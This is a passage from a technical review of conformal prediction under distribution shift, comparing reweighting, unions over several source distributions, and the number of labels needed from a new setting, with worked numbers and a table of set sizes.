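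### Reweighting for a visible input shift

Each way of shrinking robust sets adds an assumption. The reweighting method of Ai and Ren assumes that the user can estimate the input shift. Under the strongest shift in their simulation, it cut the calculated interval length from infinity to about 3.7.

The method also requires the change in how labels depend on inputs to stay within ρ at almost every input, which can be much stricter than bounding the average change. Suppose the change is 0.1 in KL on one input in ten and zero elsewhere. The bound at every input is then 0.1, while the average is 0.01. At a 90% target, a radius of 0.1 gives a level of 98.3% and a radius of 0.01 gives 93.7%, so the stricter condition makes intervals about 28% longer with Gaussian errors. This condition seems unnecessary when the weights are known. The divergence between the true test distribution and the reweighted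 calibration distribution is exactly the average change over test inputs, so the usual argument for a divergence ball holds with the smaller radius.

Poorly estimated weights undo the benefit. For inputs with many dimensions, Ai and Ren offer a variant that also estimates the distribution of scores at each input, so that the loss of coverage depends on the product of the errors in the two estimates. But its guarantee also subtracts at least 4/√n from the coverage, which is more than 12 percentage points with 1,000 points, even if both estimates are perfect. The variant did much better than this in their simulations, but a user who needs a proven guarantee needs far more data.

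### Protecting a finite list of distributions

A user with labelled data from several hospitals or regions can assume that future data will come from one of them or from a mixture. Yang and Jin (2026), in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, build an ordinary prediction set for each source and return the union. Like the worst-case baseline of Xu and colleagues, the union covers every mixture of the sources without a radius. The guarantee does not extend to a hospital that is not among the sources.

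The union can be large when the sources disagree, so Yang and Jin choose the score to keep it small. Their score is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the sources' models give to a label, with more weight on the sources that are hardest to cover at that input. Because every source uses this score, the union is a single set at the highest source threshold. In simulations with three sources and a 90% target, these sets were 34% smaller than the plain union for classification and about 22% narrower for regression. In some settings they were smaller than the sets for a single source. On real data, the sets kept close to 90% coverage in the worst source. In one case, predicting wealth from satellite images, sets calibrated on only urban or only rural areas covered as little as about 60% of cases in the other type of area.

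The simulations used about 250 calibration points per source, far fewer than a KL ball containing the same sources would need. With a list of sources, however, one source with eight or fewer calibration points makes every set trivial at a 90% target, because its own set contains all labels and the final set is the union of the sources' sets.

### Collecting labels from the new setting

Han and colleagues prove that without labels from the new setting, some prediction sets must be larger than necessary if nothing restricts the shift. They require 90% coverage in each class separately. Suppose a wildlife camera is moved to a foggy valley, and its new photographs show many blurred animals but have no labels. The blurred animals could all be dogs, or many could be foxes. The photographs look the same in both cases, so a rule without labels returns the same sets. To cover foxes in the second case,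 it must list fox on blurred photographs, which makes the sets unnecessarily large in the first. More unlabelled photographs do not help, but labels would show which case holds. A divergence ball avoids this result only because it excludes, by assumption, shifts that change the scores too much.

Han and colleagues then count the labels needed. To estimate the thresholds of K classes to within ε, all at once and with fixed confidence, the total grows in proportion to K log K/ε². With 60 classes, a 90% target and 95% confidence that every class meets it, finite thresholds require 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in all. Just above that minimum the sets are still poor:

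| Labels per class | Total labels | Set size relative to ordinary calibration on the same labels |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | 4,740 | 4.4 times |
| 99 | 5,940 | 2.9 times |
| 149 | 8,940 | 2.25 times |

The sets are larger because they come with a confidence statement, which ordinary calibration lacks. Rare classes increase set size further if labels arrive at random. In a test with 345 classes, where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, an average of 59% of the thresholds were still infinite after about 31,000 random labels. The same number of labels spread evenly across the classes would have made every threshold finite.

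Average coverage requires far fewer labels. Nine labels from the new setting are enough for a finite 90% threshold, and with 100 labels the coverage typically varies by about three percentage points from one calibration set to another. A threshold fitted to these labels requires no radius or divergence, provided the new setting does not change again. Ai and Ren suggest instead using a few labels to estimate an upper bound on ρ. That makes more sense when the user expects further shifts of a similar size, since a threshold fitted to one new setting gives no protection in the next.
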